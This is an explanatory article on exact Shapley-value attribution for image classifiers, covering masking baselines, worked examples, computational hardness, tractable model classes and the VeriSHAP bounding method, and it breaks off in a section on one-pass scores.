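# Exact Shapley attribution for image pixels: its cost, and what greedy approximations give up

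## What does it mean to give each pixel its share of a prediction?

Shapley attribution divides a machine-learning model's output among the parts of its input. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a contribution to cooperative game theory, where it splits a joint payoff among the players who produced it. For an image classifier, the payoff is the model's score for one class, and the players are the pixels or larger patches of one image.

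A classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a number for each class, such as "sheep" or "cow", but no reasons for those numbers. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, open with a photograph of several sheep for which ResNet50, a common network, also predicted a cow. Their map of the pixels that mattered for "cow" highlighted the black sheep in the group, and they suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

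An attribution is the list of numbers behind such a map, one per pixel or patch. A number is positive if that part of the image raised the class score and negative if it lowered it. In additive attribution methods, including the Shapley value, the numbers must also sum to the class score minus the model's output when it has no image content. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat this condition as the closest thing these methods have to a shared goal.

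### Hiding part of an image

A direct way to measure a patch's effect on the score is to remove the patch and record how much the score changes. Most models need every input feature in order to run (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Explaining by Removing*), so anyone who removes a feature needs a convention for what replaces it. The replacement is usually called the baseline, and covering part of an image with it is called masking.

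With a baseline in hand, the game is easy to write down. Cut the image into n units, each of which is either visible or masked as a whole. Each unit is a player, and N is the set of all n of them. A coalition is a set S of players left visible while the baseline covers the rest. The value function v(S) is the model's score for the chosen class on the resulting image:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

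Here f is the class score, x the original image, x′ the baseline and S̄ the set of masked players. Computing each value v(S) takes one run of the model on a masked image. v(N) is the score of the original image, and v(∅) is the score of the baseline, which is rarely exactly zero for a real network. For example, a plain grey image still gets a small probability of being a goldfish. The score f can be the class probability or the logit, which is the raw number the network converts into a probability. The Shapley values for the two differ by more than a scale factor.

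Covert and colleagues list several baselines that researchers have tried, including setting pixels to zero, painting them grey, blurring them, and filling the hole with the output of a generative model. LIME divides an image into superpixels (small connected regions) and fits a linear model to the classifier's scores on masked copies of the image. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME as replacing a missing superpixel with an average of the neighbouring pixels.

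None of these is neutral. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a killer whale. It uses integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a straight path from the baseline image to the real one. If the baseline is all black, the black parts of the whale get no credit, however much the prediction depends on them. With a baseline of any other constant colour, pixels of that colour get no credit. Shapley values have the same problem, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so every comparison of the prediction with and without that pixel gives a difference of zero.

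The alternatives also have problems. A blurred baseline favours fine detail, because a smooth patch of sky is nearly identical to its own blur, and Covert and colleagues note that blurring fails to remove something large and smooth, such as a mountain. Random noise sometimes lands close to a pixel's true value, which hides that pixel from the calculation, though averaging over many draws helps. In a game, a participant is either in the coalition or out of it, but for a model the analyst has to decide what a missing pixel looks like. Images that mix original and replacement pixels can also fall well outside the range of the training data.

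A toy model that Sarpong and Commey use, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), shows how much the values substituted for masked features matter. With a baseline of (0, 0), neither feature changes the output without the other, and the Shapley value gives each of them one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), masking the first feature leaves its value unchanged, so the second gets all the credit. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and each attribution is correct for its baseline.

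An analyst can average the model's output over many ways of filling in the hidden pixels instead of using one fixed baseline. Drawing the hidden pixels from other images, regardless of what is visible, gives the marginal (or interventional) value function. Drawing them from the distribution of what could plausibly surround the visible pixels gives the conditional value function, which is much harder to estimate. Sarpong and Commey stress that the two agree only when the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring pixels are not. Averaging also multiplies the number of model runs needed for each v(S), so the single baseline used in the formula above takes the least computation.

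### Averaging over every order

Take an image with three patches, A, B and C, and the following scores for the class "cat":

| Visible patches | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A and B could be the cat's two ears, and C part of its muzzle. One ear accounts for a fair part of the score, and a second adds little. The muzzle alone scores almost nothing, but it adds more once an ear is visible.

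A's share of the 0.8 is hard to determine because A's effect on the score depends on which other patches are visible. The scores of the patches shown alone can't serve as their shares, since they add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9. The marginal contribution of a player i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the score when i joins S. For patch A, this is 0.4 when no other patch is visible, 0.1 when only B is, 0.5 when only C is, and 0.2 when both are.

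Shapley's answer is to reveal the players one at a time, write down what each adds at the moment it appears, and average over every order in which this could happen. With n players there are n! orders, so

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

where π runs over the orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players that come before i in the order π. Lundberg and Lee, whose SHAP framework takes its name from the Shapley value, give the reason for averaging: when a model is non-linear or its inputs depend on one another, the order of arrival changes the credit, and no single order has a better claim than the rest. (They were not the first to apply the idea to single predictions. Sarpong and Commey trace it back to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko.)

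For three patches there are six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B, A, C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A's six contributions are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Their average is 0.3, which is A's share of the prediction. B's share is also 0.3, and C's is 0.2.

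Each ear gets less than its solo score of 0.4 because in some orders the other ear has already raised the score. C gets twice its solo score because it is usually added when an ear is already there to combine with. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-player example in which every player's Shapley value is lower than its solo earnings. The players earn 7, 11 and 14 alone but only 25 together, and their Shapley values are about 5.3, 8.3 and 11.3.

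The table contains some repetition. Orders (A, B, C) and (A, C, B) both begin with A, so A's contribution is the same 0.4 in each: it depends on which players came earlier and not on how they were arranged, nor on what follows. Collecting the orders that share the same set of predecessors gives the other standard form of the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

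The weight on S is the fraction of all n! orders in which the members of S, and no other pixels, come before i. Such an order begins with the members of S in any order (|S|! ways), followed by i, then the remaining pixels in any order ((n − |S| − 1)! ways), so the weight is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. The two formulas are therefore the same sum with its terms grouped differently.

For patch A the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for {B}, 1/6 for {C} and 1/3 for {B, C}:

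$$\phi_A = \tfrac13(0.4)+\tfrac16(0.1)+\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac13(0.2) = 0.3$$

The weights are also probabilities. The Shapley value of player i is its expected marginal contribution to a coalition drawn at random in two steps: first a size from 0 to n − 1, with each size equally likely, and then a coalition of that size from the players other than i. There are few very small or very large coalitions, so each one carries a lot of weight, while a typical half-visible image carries almost none.

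Both formulas become hopeless as recipes long before n reaches the number of pixels in a photograph. As definitions they are exact.

### Why this average and no other

There are many other ways to average marginal contributions. The case for Shapley's is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, that each sound reasonable alone.

Efficiency means that the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅). The last column of the table shows why the Shapley value satisfies this: within any one order, the contributions telescope from the empty image to the full one, so every row, and therefore their average, sums to 0.8. Symmetry means that two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same share, as A and B do here. Under the null-player axiom, a player that never changes the score, such as a black pixel under a black baseline, gets a share of zero. Under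 linearity, if a system adds the scores of two classifiers, a patch's share in the sum is the sum of its shares in each.

Lists of these axioms vary in length. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives three and attributes them to Shapley. These three are enough, because the null-player axiom follows from his efficiency axiom, which says that the shares in a group T add up to v(T) whenever players outside T never affect the score. If player i is null, this applies to both N and N without i. The two groups have equal totals, so i's share must be zero.

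The proof of uniqueness is short enough to sketch, and Sarpong and Commey do so. Consider an artificial game that pays 1 when every player in some set T is visible and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null, so they get nothing. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they split the 1 equally and each gets 1/|T|. The axioms therefore leave no freedom at all in games of this kind. But every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games, one for each non-empty T, and linearity then fixes the shares in v as well. (When v(∅) is not zero, subtract it from every score first. This changes no marginal contribution.)

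Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a different set of conditions. The most important is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every context, the feature's attribution must not fall. Consistency is easier to defend than linearity to someone who suspects that linearity is assumed for mathematical convenience, because users would complain if a feature contributed more and its attribution fell.

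The theorem settles how to divide the score once v is fixed, but not how to choose v. With a black baseline, the killer whale's black skin gets zero credit even though every axiom is satisfied. Efficiency is optional too. The Banzhaf value, a later relative that Sarpong and Commey also discuss, weights every coalition equally, and its shares need not add up to the total. Someone who only wants to rank patches may not care about the total, in which case the uniqueness result is weaker than it first appears.

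### Insertion and deletion curves

Most users of an attribution want a ranking, and a standard test of one uses two curves proposed by Petsiuk and colleagues. The insertion curve tracks the class probability as we reveal pixels in a fully masked image, most important first. The deletion curve tracks it as we mask pixels in the same order, starting from the full image. A good ranking should make the insertion curve rise early and the deletion curve fall early, so a high area under the curve (AUC) is good for insertion and a low one is good for deletion.

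They wanted to avoid relying on human judgement. The usual test compared a heatmap with a box that a person had drawn around the object. They gave the counterexample of a photograph of a car on a road. If the network's "car" score depends partly on the road, an accurate attribution should highlight the road, but this would lower its score on the box test.

The Shapley ranking of the three patches is A, B, C, with A and B tied and listed alphabetically. Inserting the patches in that order gives scores of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, and deleting them in that order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. With straight lines between the points and a horizontal axis from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is about 0.43 for insertion and 0.37 for deletion.

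The baseline matters here too, and Petsiuk and colleagues used a different one for each curve. For insertion, they started with a blurred copy of the picture to avoid sharp artificial edges, since revealing an oval region on a plain canvas can make a classifier output "balloon". For deletion, they painted the pixels a constant value, because blurring small regions does little to lower a good classifier's score. Both choices are sensible, but a different baseline means a different v, so the two published numbers for a heatmap come from two different games. A method can do well on one and badly on the other for that reason alone.

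### Fair credit and the smallest sufficient set

Suppose the question is not how much each patch deserves but which few patches would be enough. Covert and colleagues separate these as feature attribution, which returns a score for every feature, and feature selection, which returns a set. Selection itself comes in several versions. One looks for the smallest set that keeps the score above a threshold t:

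$$\min_{S\subseteq N} |S| \quad\text{subject to}\quad v(S)\ge t$$

Another fixes the size of the set and maximises v(S). A third looks for a small set whose removal brings the score down.

Covert and colleagues describe selection as a coarse kind of attribution, with importance reduced to yes or no. This is a fair description of the output, but rounding Shapley values does not always produce the right set. In the three-patch example with a threshold of 0.6, the smallest sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, each made up of one ear and the muzzle. The two patches with the highest Shapley values are the ears, A and B, which together reach only 0.5, the lowest score of any pair. The Shapley values are still correct. The ears get equal credit because they are interchangeable, and for the same reason a smallest sufficient set includes only one of them.

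Sarpong and Commey cite a similar warning from Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who constructed counterexamples for selecting features across a whole dataset and concluded that the Shapley axioms alone do not make the Shapley value suitable for choosing subsets of features.

If the goal is instead to destroy the prediction, A and B are the right pair to hide. Hiding both leaves a score of 0.1, while hiding one ear and the muzzle leaves 0.4. The insertion and deletion curves show the same reversal. Reordering the patches as A, C, B raises the insertion area from 0.43 to 0.47, which is better, but also raises the deletion area from 0.37 to 0.47, which is worse.

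## Why is the exact calculation so expensive, and can it be avoided?

Some accounts describe the computation of the Shapley value as factorial and others as exponential, depending on which of the two formulas above they have in mind. The average over orders has n! terms, while the sum over subsets has 2ⁿ⁻¹, one for each coalition that leaves out player i. For 20 patches, that is about 2.4 quintillion terms for the average and about half a million for the sum.

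Most of the computation goes into model evaluations, each of which is one forward pass of the network on one masked image. Subtracting and averaging the scores takes very little computation by comparison. In the three-patch example, the six orders contain 18 marginal contributions, each a difference between two scores, so an analyst who recomputed every score would run the model 36 times. But three patches allow only eight masked images. The coalition {A, B} occurs in both A, B, C and B, A, C, and the network returns 0.5 each time, so the analyst can store the score and reuse it.

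The repetition grows rapidly with the number of players. The members of a given coalition of s players fill the first s positions in s!(n − s)! of the orders. With 20 patches, each coalition of ten therefore comes up in 10! × 10! orders, or about 13 trillion. If the scores are stored, each subset needs to be evaluated only once, for a total of 2ⁿ evaluations.

The factorials in the subset formula only set the weights. The weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! depends only on the size of S. For 20 patches, the sizes run from 0 to 19, and sizes k and 19 − k have the same weight, so there are ten different weights.

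Computing one player's exact Shapley value takes as many model evaluations as computing every player's. Player i's value uses v(S) and v(S ∪ {i}) for every coalition S without i, and together these cover all 2ⁿ coalitions. Once those scores are stored, the other players' values need only arithmetic.

| Players n | Orders, n! | Coalitions, 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ evaluations at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
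| 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 milliseconds |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 196 (a 14×14 patch grid) | 5.1 × 10³⁶⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁵⁹ | 3 × 10⁴⁸ years |
| 784 (a 28×28 image) | 3.2 × 10¹⁹³⁰ | 1.0 × 10²³⁶ | 3 × 10²²⁵ years |

(For three players the factorial is actually the smaller number. It overtakes at four, with 24 orders against 16 coalitions.)

Storing the model's output for each subset of patches, so that it can be reused, makes the exact calculation feasible for 20 patches. Without storage, running 20 forward passes for each of the 20! orders would take about 1.5 billion years at 1,000 evaluations per second. For 196 patches, neither storage nor faster hardware makes the calculation feasible. Each added patch doubles the number of subsets, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more patches. At the original speed, a day is enough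 for 26 patches and a year for 34. A million such machines could handle 54 in a year.

### What researchers have enumerated

In practice, people who want exact values for an image group its pixels into fewer, larger players. *SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) tests a sampling method against exact values. One of the models tested was a vision transformer, a network that reads an image as a grid of square patches, in this case 12 × 12 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Those 144 patches have about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions, so the researchers merged them into a 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 grid and switched each block on or off as a whole, which required 512 or 65,536 evaluations. For ResNet18, a convolutional network, they used 14 superpixels and evaluated all 16,384 coalitions for each image.

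In the 4 × 4 version, each player is a square of 96 × 96 pixels. The values are exact for those 16 squares, but a single value may cover both an ear and the wall behind it.

### Every masked image matters

An algorithm that can only run the model must evaluate every coalition to compute exact Shapley values. Changing one coalition's score changes every player's value, even if all the other scores stay the same, because each score enters every player's value with a non-zero weight. In the three-patch example, v({A, B}) has weight +1/6 in the values of A and B, and −1/3 in the value of C. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.56 would raise the values of A and B by 0.01 each and lower the value of C by 0.02. An algorithm that never ran the model on {A, B} would have the same data in both cases, so it couldn't determine which values were correct.

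So an exact shortcut has to use something other than the model's outputs, such as its weights or some known restriction on its form.

### Counting with Shapley values

For neural networks in general, reading the weights doesn't help enough either. The reason is that Shapley values can count.

Deciding whether any combination of yes/no inputs makes a logical formula such as "x₁ or x₂" true is the best-known NP-complete problem. Counting how many combinations make it true is a problem in #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems that ask how many candidate solutions pass a quick check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in #P. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a count above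 zero proves that one does, and computer scientists widely believe it is much harder.

Now treat the formula g as the model and its inputs as the players. Fill in the hidden inputs with fair coin flips and let v(S) be the average output, which is the marginal value function from the previous section. With nothing visible, v(∅) is the fraction of all 2ⁿ inputs that make g true. With everything visible, v(N) is just g(x), a single run. The efficiency axiom says that the Shapley values add up to the difference, so

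$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i = g(x) - \frac{\#g}{2^n}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \#g = 2^n\Bigl(g(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\Bigr)$$

where #g is the number of satisfying inputs. For "x₁ or x₂" at x = (1, 1), v(∅) is 3/4, all other scores are 1, and each player's Shapley value is 1/8. The formula gives 4 × (1 − 1/4) = 3, which is right: three of the four inputs satisfy it.

A fast way to compute Shapley values would therefore also be a fast way to count satisfying inputs, by adding up n Shapley values. The same difficulty applies to neural networks because they can compute logical formulas. For inputs of 0 and 1, "x and y" equals max(0, x + y − 1), the kind of unit that modern networks consist of, and "not x" equals 1 − x. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) credits the hardness result to Van den Broeck and colleagues.

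This argument depends on the coin flips. With a single fixed baseline, v(∅) is one run of the model, and the count can't be recovered from the sum of the Shapley values. This argument therefore doesn't show that the exact calculation is hard with a plain grey baseline.

They are not, as Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove for several kinds of network. A simple construction gives the idea. Let the original image be all ones and the baseline all zeros. Add one extra pixel that works as a master switch: when it is on, the model returns g, and when it is off, the model returns 0. The marginal contribution of the switch to a coalition S is then 1 if S satisfies g and 0 otherwise. Its Shapley value is a weighted count of satisfying coalitions, with every weight positive, so it is above zero exactly when g has a solution.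 Merely deciding whether a pixel deserves any credit at all is already NP-hard. (An estimate with a small absolute error doesn't get round this, because a lone satisfying coalition may be worth far less than the error.)

### Models that escape

Some models allow a fast exact calculation. The Shapley value weights every coalition size equally, so an exact method needs only n numbers for each player, its mean marginal contribution at each size. For patch A, these means are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The calculation can be fast if the model's form lets us compute these means without evaluating every coalition.

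Additive models are the easiest case because each pixel adds the same amount to every coalition, so its n means are all equal.

A decision tree runs an input through a series of yes/no tests, each on a single feature ("is pixel 40 brighter than 0.5?"), until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. For a fixed baseline, p of the features on the path to a leaf with output ℓ pass their tests only with their original values, and another q pass only with their baseline values. Features that pass with either value make no difference. If any feature fails with both values, no coalition reaches the leaf. Otherwise, the leaf adds ℓ to v(S) exactly when S contains all p features of the first kind and none of the q features of the second.

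Reveal the features in random order. A feature of the first kind turns the leaf on if it arrives after the other p − 1 and before all q. A feature of the second kind turns it off if it arrives after all p and before the other q − 1. Their shares of this leaf are

$$+\,\ell\,\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\,\ell\,\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}$$

The tree's output is a sum over leaves, so by linearity a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares from each leaf. A tree with 1,000 leaves, each reached after ten tests, requires computing at most 10,000 shares, whether the image has 196 pixels or 784. TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for tree models since Lundberg and colleagues published it in 2020, uses this kind of calculation and reuses work across leaves.

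Because Shapley values are linear, the method also works for an ensemble that sums the outputs of many trees, but not for one whose trees vote on a class label. Marzouk and colleagues find that exact values can be computed in polynomial time for summed ensembles but are NP-hard or #P-hard to compute for voting ones.

Additive models also have easy and hard cases. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, show that exact Shapley values take polynomial time when the model outputs a sum and each feature has a small, fixed set of possible values, such as the 256 values of an 8-bit pixel. When the model instead compares the sum with a threshold and outputs a class, the problem becomes #P-complete, because the analyst has to count how many coalitions push the sum past the threshold. This counting problem is related to the knapsack problem. Rounding the model's coefficients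 to low precision makes it manageable again, since a table of running totals then stays small.

Image attributions normally explain a probability or a logit, so they can avoid the thresholding problem. The choice of value function is harder to avoid. Marzouk and colleagues show that Shapley values for a single tree can be computed in polynomial time with a fixed baseline or the marginal value function. The conditional value function requires the filling to be plausible given the visible features. With it, explaining the same tree is NP-hard if the distribution is a finite dataset, and #P-hard if it is a hidden Markov model (a standard model of sequences with unobserved states). The leaf argument fails in these cases because the probability that a hidden feature satisfies its test now depends on which other features are visible. Many people want realistic filling for photographs, but it makes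 the calculation difficult even for models that are otherwise easy to explain.

A broader family escapes by factorising the whole table of scores. Suppose each player j has two small matrices, one for when it is visible and one for when it is hidden, and that multiplying the appropriate matrices together in a row, with a fixed vector at each end, gives v(S). This is a tensor train, in slightly simplified form. The sum of v over all 2ⁿ coalitions is then a single product, in which each player contributes the sum of its two matrices. To keep coalition sizes apart, multiply each "visible" matrix by a symbol t:

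$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(M_j^{\text{hidden}} + t\,M_j^{\text{visible}}\bigr)$$

The coefficient of tᵏ is the sum of the terms for all coalitions of size k. Replacing player i's factor with the difference between its visible and hidden matrices turns the coefficients into the totals of player i's marginal contributions for each coalition size. The Shapley value can be computed from these totals alone.

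Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove that the calculation for tensor trains also parallelises well. Pairs of matrices can be multiplied at the same time, so a row of 196 matrices reduces to one in eight rounds. Decision trees, summed tree ensembles and linear models can all be written as tensor trains. An exact algorithm also exists for general tensor networks, whose connections need not form a chain, but multiplying out such a network can be hard.

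The same three researchers use this translation to study binarised neural networks, in which every weight and every activation is +1 or −1. Limiting the number of layers to a constant doesn't help: the Shapley values remain hard. It is easy to see how a shallow network could already be difficult. One hidden layer is enough to check a formula written as a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅", with one hidden unit for each clause and an output unit that checks whether all of them passed. (A strictly binarised network has no zero weights with which to ignore the inputs a clause leaves out, so the argument needs more care there.)

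Limiting the width of the layers helps. Roughly, this is because an algorithm can feed in the inputs one at a time and keep a running count for each unit of the first layer. With w units there are at most (n + 1)ʷ combinations of counts, however many coalitions lead to them, and for a fixed w this is polynomial in n. Capping how high each count needs to go makes the problem easier still. But because w is the exponent, the polynomial bound is little help for wide layers, and even the small digit classifier in *Verified SHAP* has a layer 392 units wide.

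| Model | Value function | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, summed tree ensembles | single baseline or marginal | polynomial time |
| The same models | conditional, with dependent features | NP-hard or #P-hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote | all three | NP-hard or #P-hard |
| Additive regression, few values per feature | independent features | polynomial time |
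| Additive classification, few values per feature | independent features | #P-complete |
| Tensor trains | marginal | polynomial time |
| Binarised networks of constant depth | marginal | hard |
| Binarised networks of bounded width | marginal | polynomial time |

### Provable bounds for neural networks

Hardness results describe the worst case. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and Shapley values may be much easier to compute for a trained image classifier. Boetius and colleagues take advantage of this possibility with VeriSHAP, an algorithm that uses the network's weights to compute a lower and an upper bound on each Shapley value. The bounds tighten as it runs, and given enough time they meet at the exact value.

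Its main tool, bound propagation, comes from neural network verification, where researchers try to prove statements such as "no small change to this image alters the predicted class". Bound propagation starts from a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain the output. For masking, each player has a number that is 1 when the player is visible and 0 when it is hidden. An undecided player gets the whole range from 0 to 1. One pass through the network then bounds v(S) for every coalition that the undecided players could still form.

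For example, suppose patch A has a Shapley value of 0.3. Its marginal contribution is 0.4 to the empty coalition, 0.1 to {B}, 0.5 to {C} and 0.2 to {B, C}. If we know only that all four contributions lie between 0.1 and 0.5, then we know only that the Shapley value does too. We can narrow this range by splitting the coalitions by whether B is visible. The contributions run from 0.1 to 0.2 with B and from 0.4 to 0.5 without it. Each group carries half of the total weight, so the Shapley value must lie between (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25 and (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35.

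Splitting on C first would have given a range of 0.15 to 0.45, which is much less informative. B is the better choice because A's contribution depends far more on B, the other ear, than on C.

The general rule has the same shape. VeriSHAP divides the coalitions into branches, each of which fixes some players as visible and others as hidden and leaves the rest open. The weight of a branch is the chance that, in a random order, all of its visible players come before i and all of its hidden players come after. With r visible players among s fixed ones, this is r!(s − r)!/(s + 1)!, so nobody has to add up the weights of individual coalitions. Multiply each branch's bounds by its weight, add up the results, and the totals are bounds on the Shapley value. The algorithm keeps splitting the branches that contribute most to the remaining gap, and drops a branch once its two bounds coincide. (The implementation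 bounds the scores rather than the contributions, so that one set of branches serves all players at once.)

The savings depend on how tight the bounds are. If a pixel x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic bounds x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two terms as if they could differ. Boetius and colleagues mainly use a method that tracks linear relationships and cancels such terms. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, after at most 400 seconds on one test case, their method bounded the Shapley values to within 1.13% of the network's output, compared with 28.77% for interval arithmetic.

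They compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, an optimised program that enumerates every coalition, on networks trained on tabular data. Each score was an average over 100 background samples. These are median times on one GPU for the first ten test cases. "Within 10%" means that every bound differs from the midpoint by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means that the program ran out of GPU memory or exceeded the 600-second limit.

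| Features n | Dataset | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Obesity | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| 20 | German | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| 22 | Mushroom | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| 23 | Default | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| 25 | Auto | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| 30 | Breast cancer | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| 38 | Annealing | – | 269 s | – | – |
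| 60 | Sonar | – | 13 s | – | – |

Brute force is faster than VeriSHAP for up to 20 features but fails beyond that. VeriSHAP computes exact values for up to 25 features and useful bounds for some larger problems. Five extra features is a modest gain for exact values, though it means 32 times as many coalitions.

Boetius and colleagues tested a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. They divided a picture of a "2" into an 8 × 8 grid and asked what each square contributed to the network's score for "4". The 64 squares form 2⁶⁴ coalitions, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and evaluating them all at 1,000 per second would take more than 500 million years. VeriSHAP computed the exact values for all 64 squares in 34 seconds, and the broad pattern was visible after 25.

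Boetius and colleagues explain that the algorithm could detect large groups of coalitions with identical scores. The image probably helped a lot, because MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background and the baseline was all zeros. If zero means black, every square in the empty margin is a null player. The outer ring of an 8 × 8 grid has 28 squares, most or all of them likely to be empty, so the game may effectively have had closer to 36 players than 64. That would still be too many to enumerate every coalition, but a photograph doesn't have an empty margin like this.

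The networks were also small. The digit classifier's two convolutional layers have 4 and 8 channels, and the main network for the mushroom data has one hidden layer of eight units. Computation time also depends on the type of unit. On the mushroom data, exact values took 25 seconds for a network of ReLU units, whose output is piecewise linear, and 670 seconds for one with smooth tanh units.

The number of players alone does not predict the running time well. VeriSHAP took five times as long with 23 features as with 22, and it failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with 28, 56 and 58 features but succeeded on the one with 60. It depends on a player's marginal contribution staying nearly constant, or at least nearly linear, across large groups of coalitions. For a linear model, the contribution is the same for every coalition, so the two bounds meet at the first step, however many pixels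 there are.

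## When does one pass over the pixels give the right answer?

For a linear model, one pass over the pixels gives the exact Shapley values, so no bounds are necessary. The pass can use either of two scores. The single-insertion score of pixel i is the effect of showing only that pixel on the baseline, v({i}) − v(∅). The single-deletion score is the effect of hiding only that pixel in the original image, v(N) − v(N∖{i}). Either way, scoring every pixel takes n + 1 model evaluations, one for the starting image and one for each pixel. A grid of 196 patches takes 197 evaluations instead of 10⁵⁹.

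The same scores are just as easy to compute for a deep network, but one pass is guaranteed to be exact only if pixels don't interact in the value function, so that each adds the same amount whatever else is visible. Calling pixels "independent", or nearly so, can mean this. It can also mean that pixel values are statistically independent across the data, or refer to the fact that random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, and neither of these guarantees exact scores.

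### Independence in the data

Two pixels are statistically independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the odds for the other. Sarpong and Commey point out that the conditional and marginal value functions are the same when pixels are independent. This makes each v(S) easier to compute but doesn't reduce the number of coalitions.

Lundberg and Lee keep the two issues apart. They simplify the conditional value function in two steps:

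$$\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, z_{\bar S})]\;\approx\; f(x_S, \mathbb{E}[z_{\bar S}])$$

The first step assumes that the features are independent. The second assumes that the model is linear, so its average output over many fillings equals its output on the average filling. If both assumptions hold, one run on an image with the gaps set to mean values replaces a separate run for every filling.

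For a linear model with weights wᵢ, credit under the marginal value function is then just weight times deviation from the mean:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$$

A pixel with weight 2, value 0.9 and average value 0.4 gets a credit of 1. (Lundberg and Lee give the model's intercept as the base value to which the credits are added. For the total to come out right, the base has to be the mean prediction, which is the same thing only if the weighted feature means cancel.)

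If the function is not linear, both one-pass scores can be wrong even when the pixels are independent. Consider f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where each pixel is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output at (1, 1) is explained with the marginal value function. The average output is 1/4 with no pixels visible, 1/2 with one visible, and 1 with both visible. Single insertion therefore gives each pixel 1/4 and single deletion gives each 1/2, but the Shapley value of each is 3/8.

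One pass over a linear model is still exact when pixels are dependent, if we use a fixed baseline or the marginal value function, because neither depends on how visible and hidden pixels vary together. This holds even for an image that consists entirely of near-duplicate neighbours.

With the conditional value function, one pass can give the wrong answer even when the model reads only one pixel. Suppose the model returns x₁, and the other pixel, x₂, always equals x₁. Both are 1 in this image, and their average over all images is 0. Revealing either pixel determines the output, so v is 0 when both are hidden and 1 otherwise. Single insertion therefore gives each pixel 1 and single deletion gives each 0, but the Shapley value gives each one half, including x₂, which the model never reads. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, mention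 a real model for predicting mortality that didn't use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure.

Statistical independence between pixels can prevent interactions in the conditional value function of a linear model. It can't remove interactions that the model itself creates, and it makes no difference when missing pixels are replaced with a grey baseline.

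### What the one-pass scores leave out

The size of the error is easiest to see after splitting the score into interaction terms. The term m(T) is the part of the score that appears only when all the players in T are visible together, and the score of any coalition is the sum of the terms inside it:

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq S} m(T)$$

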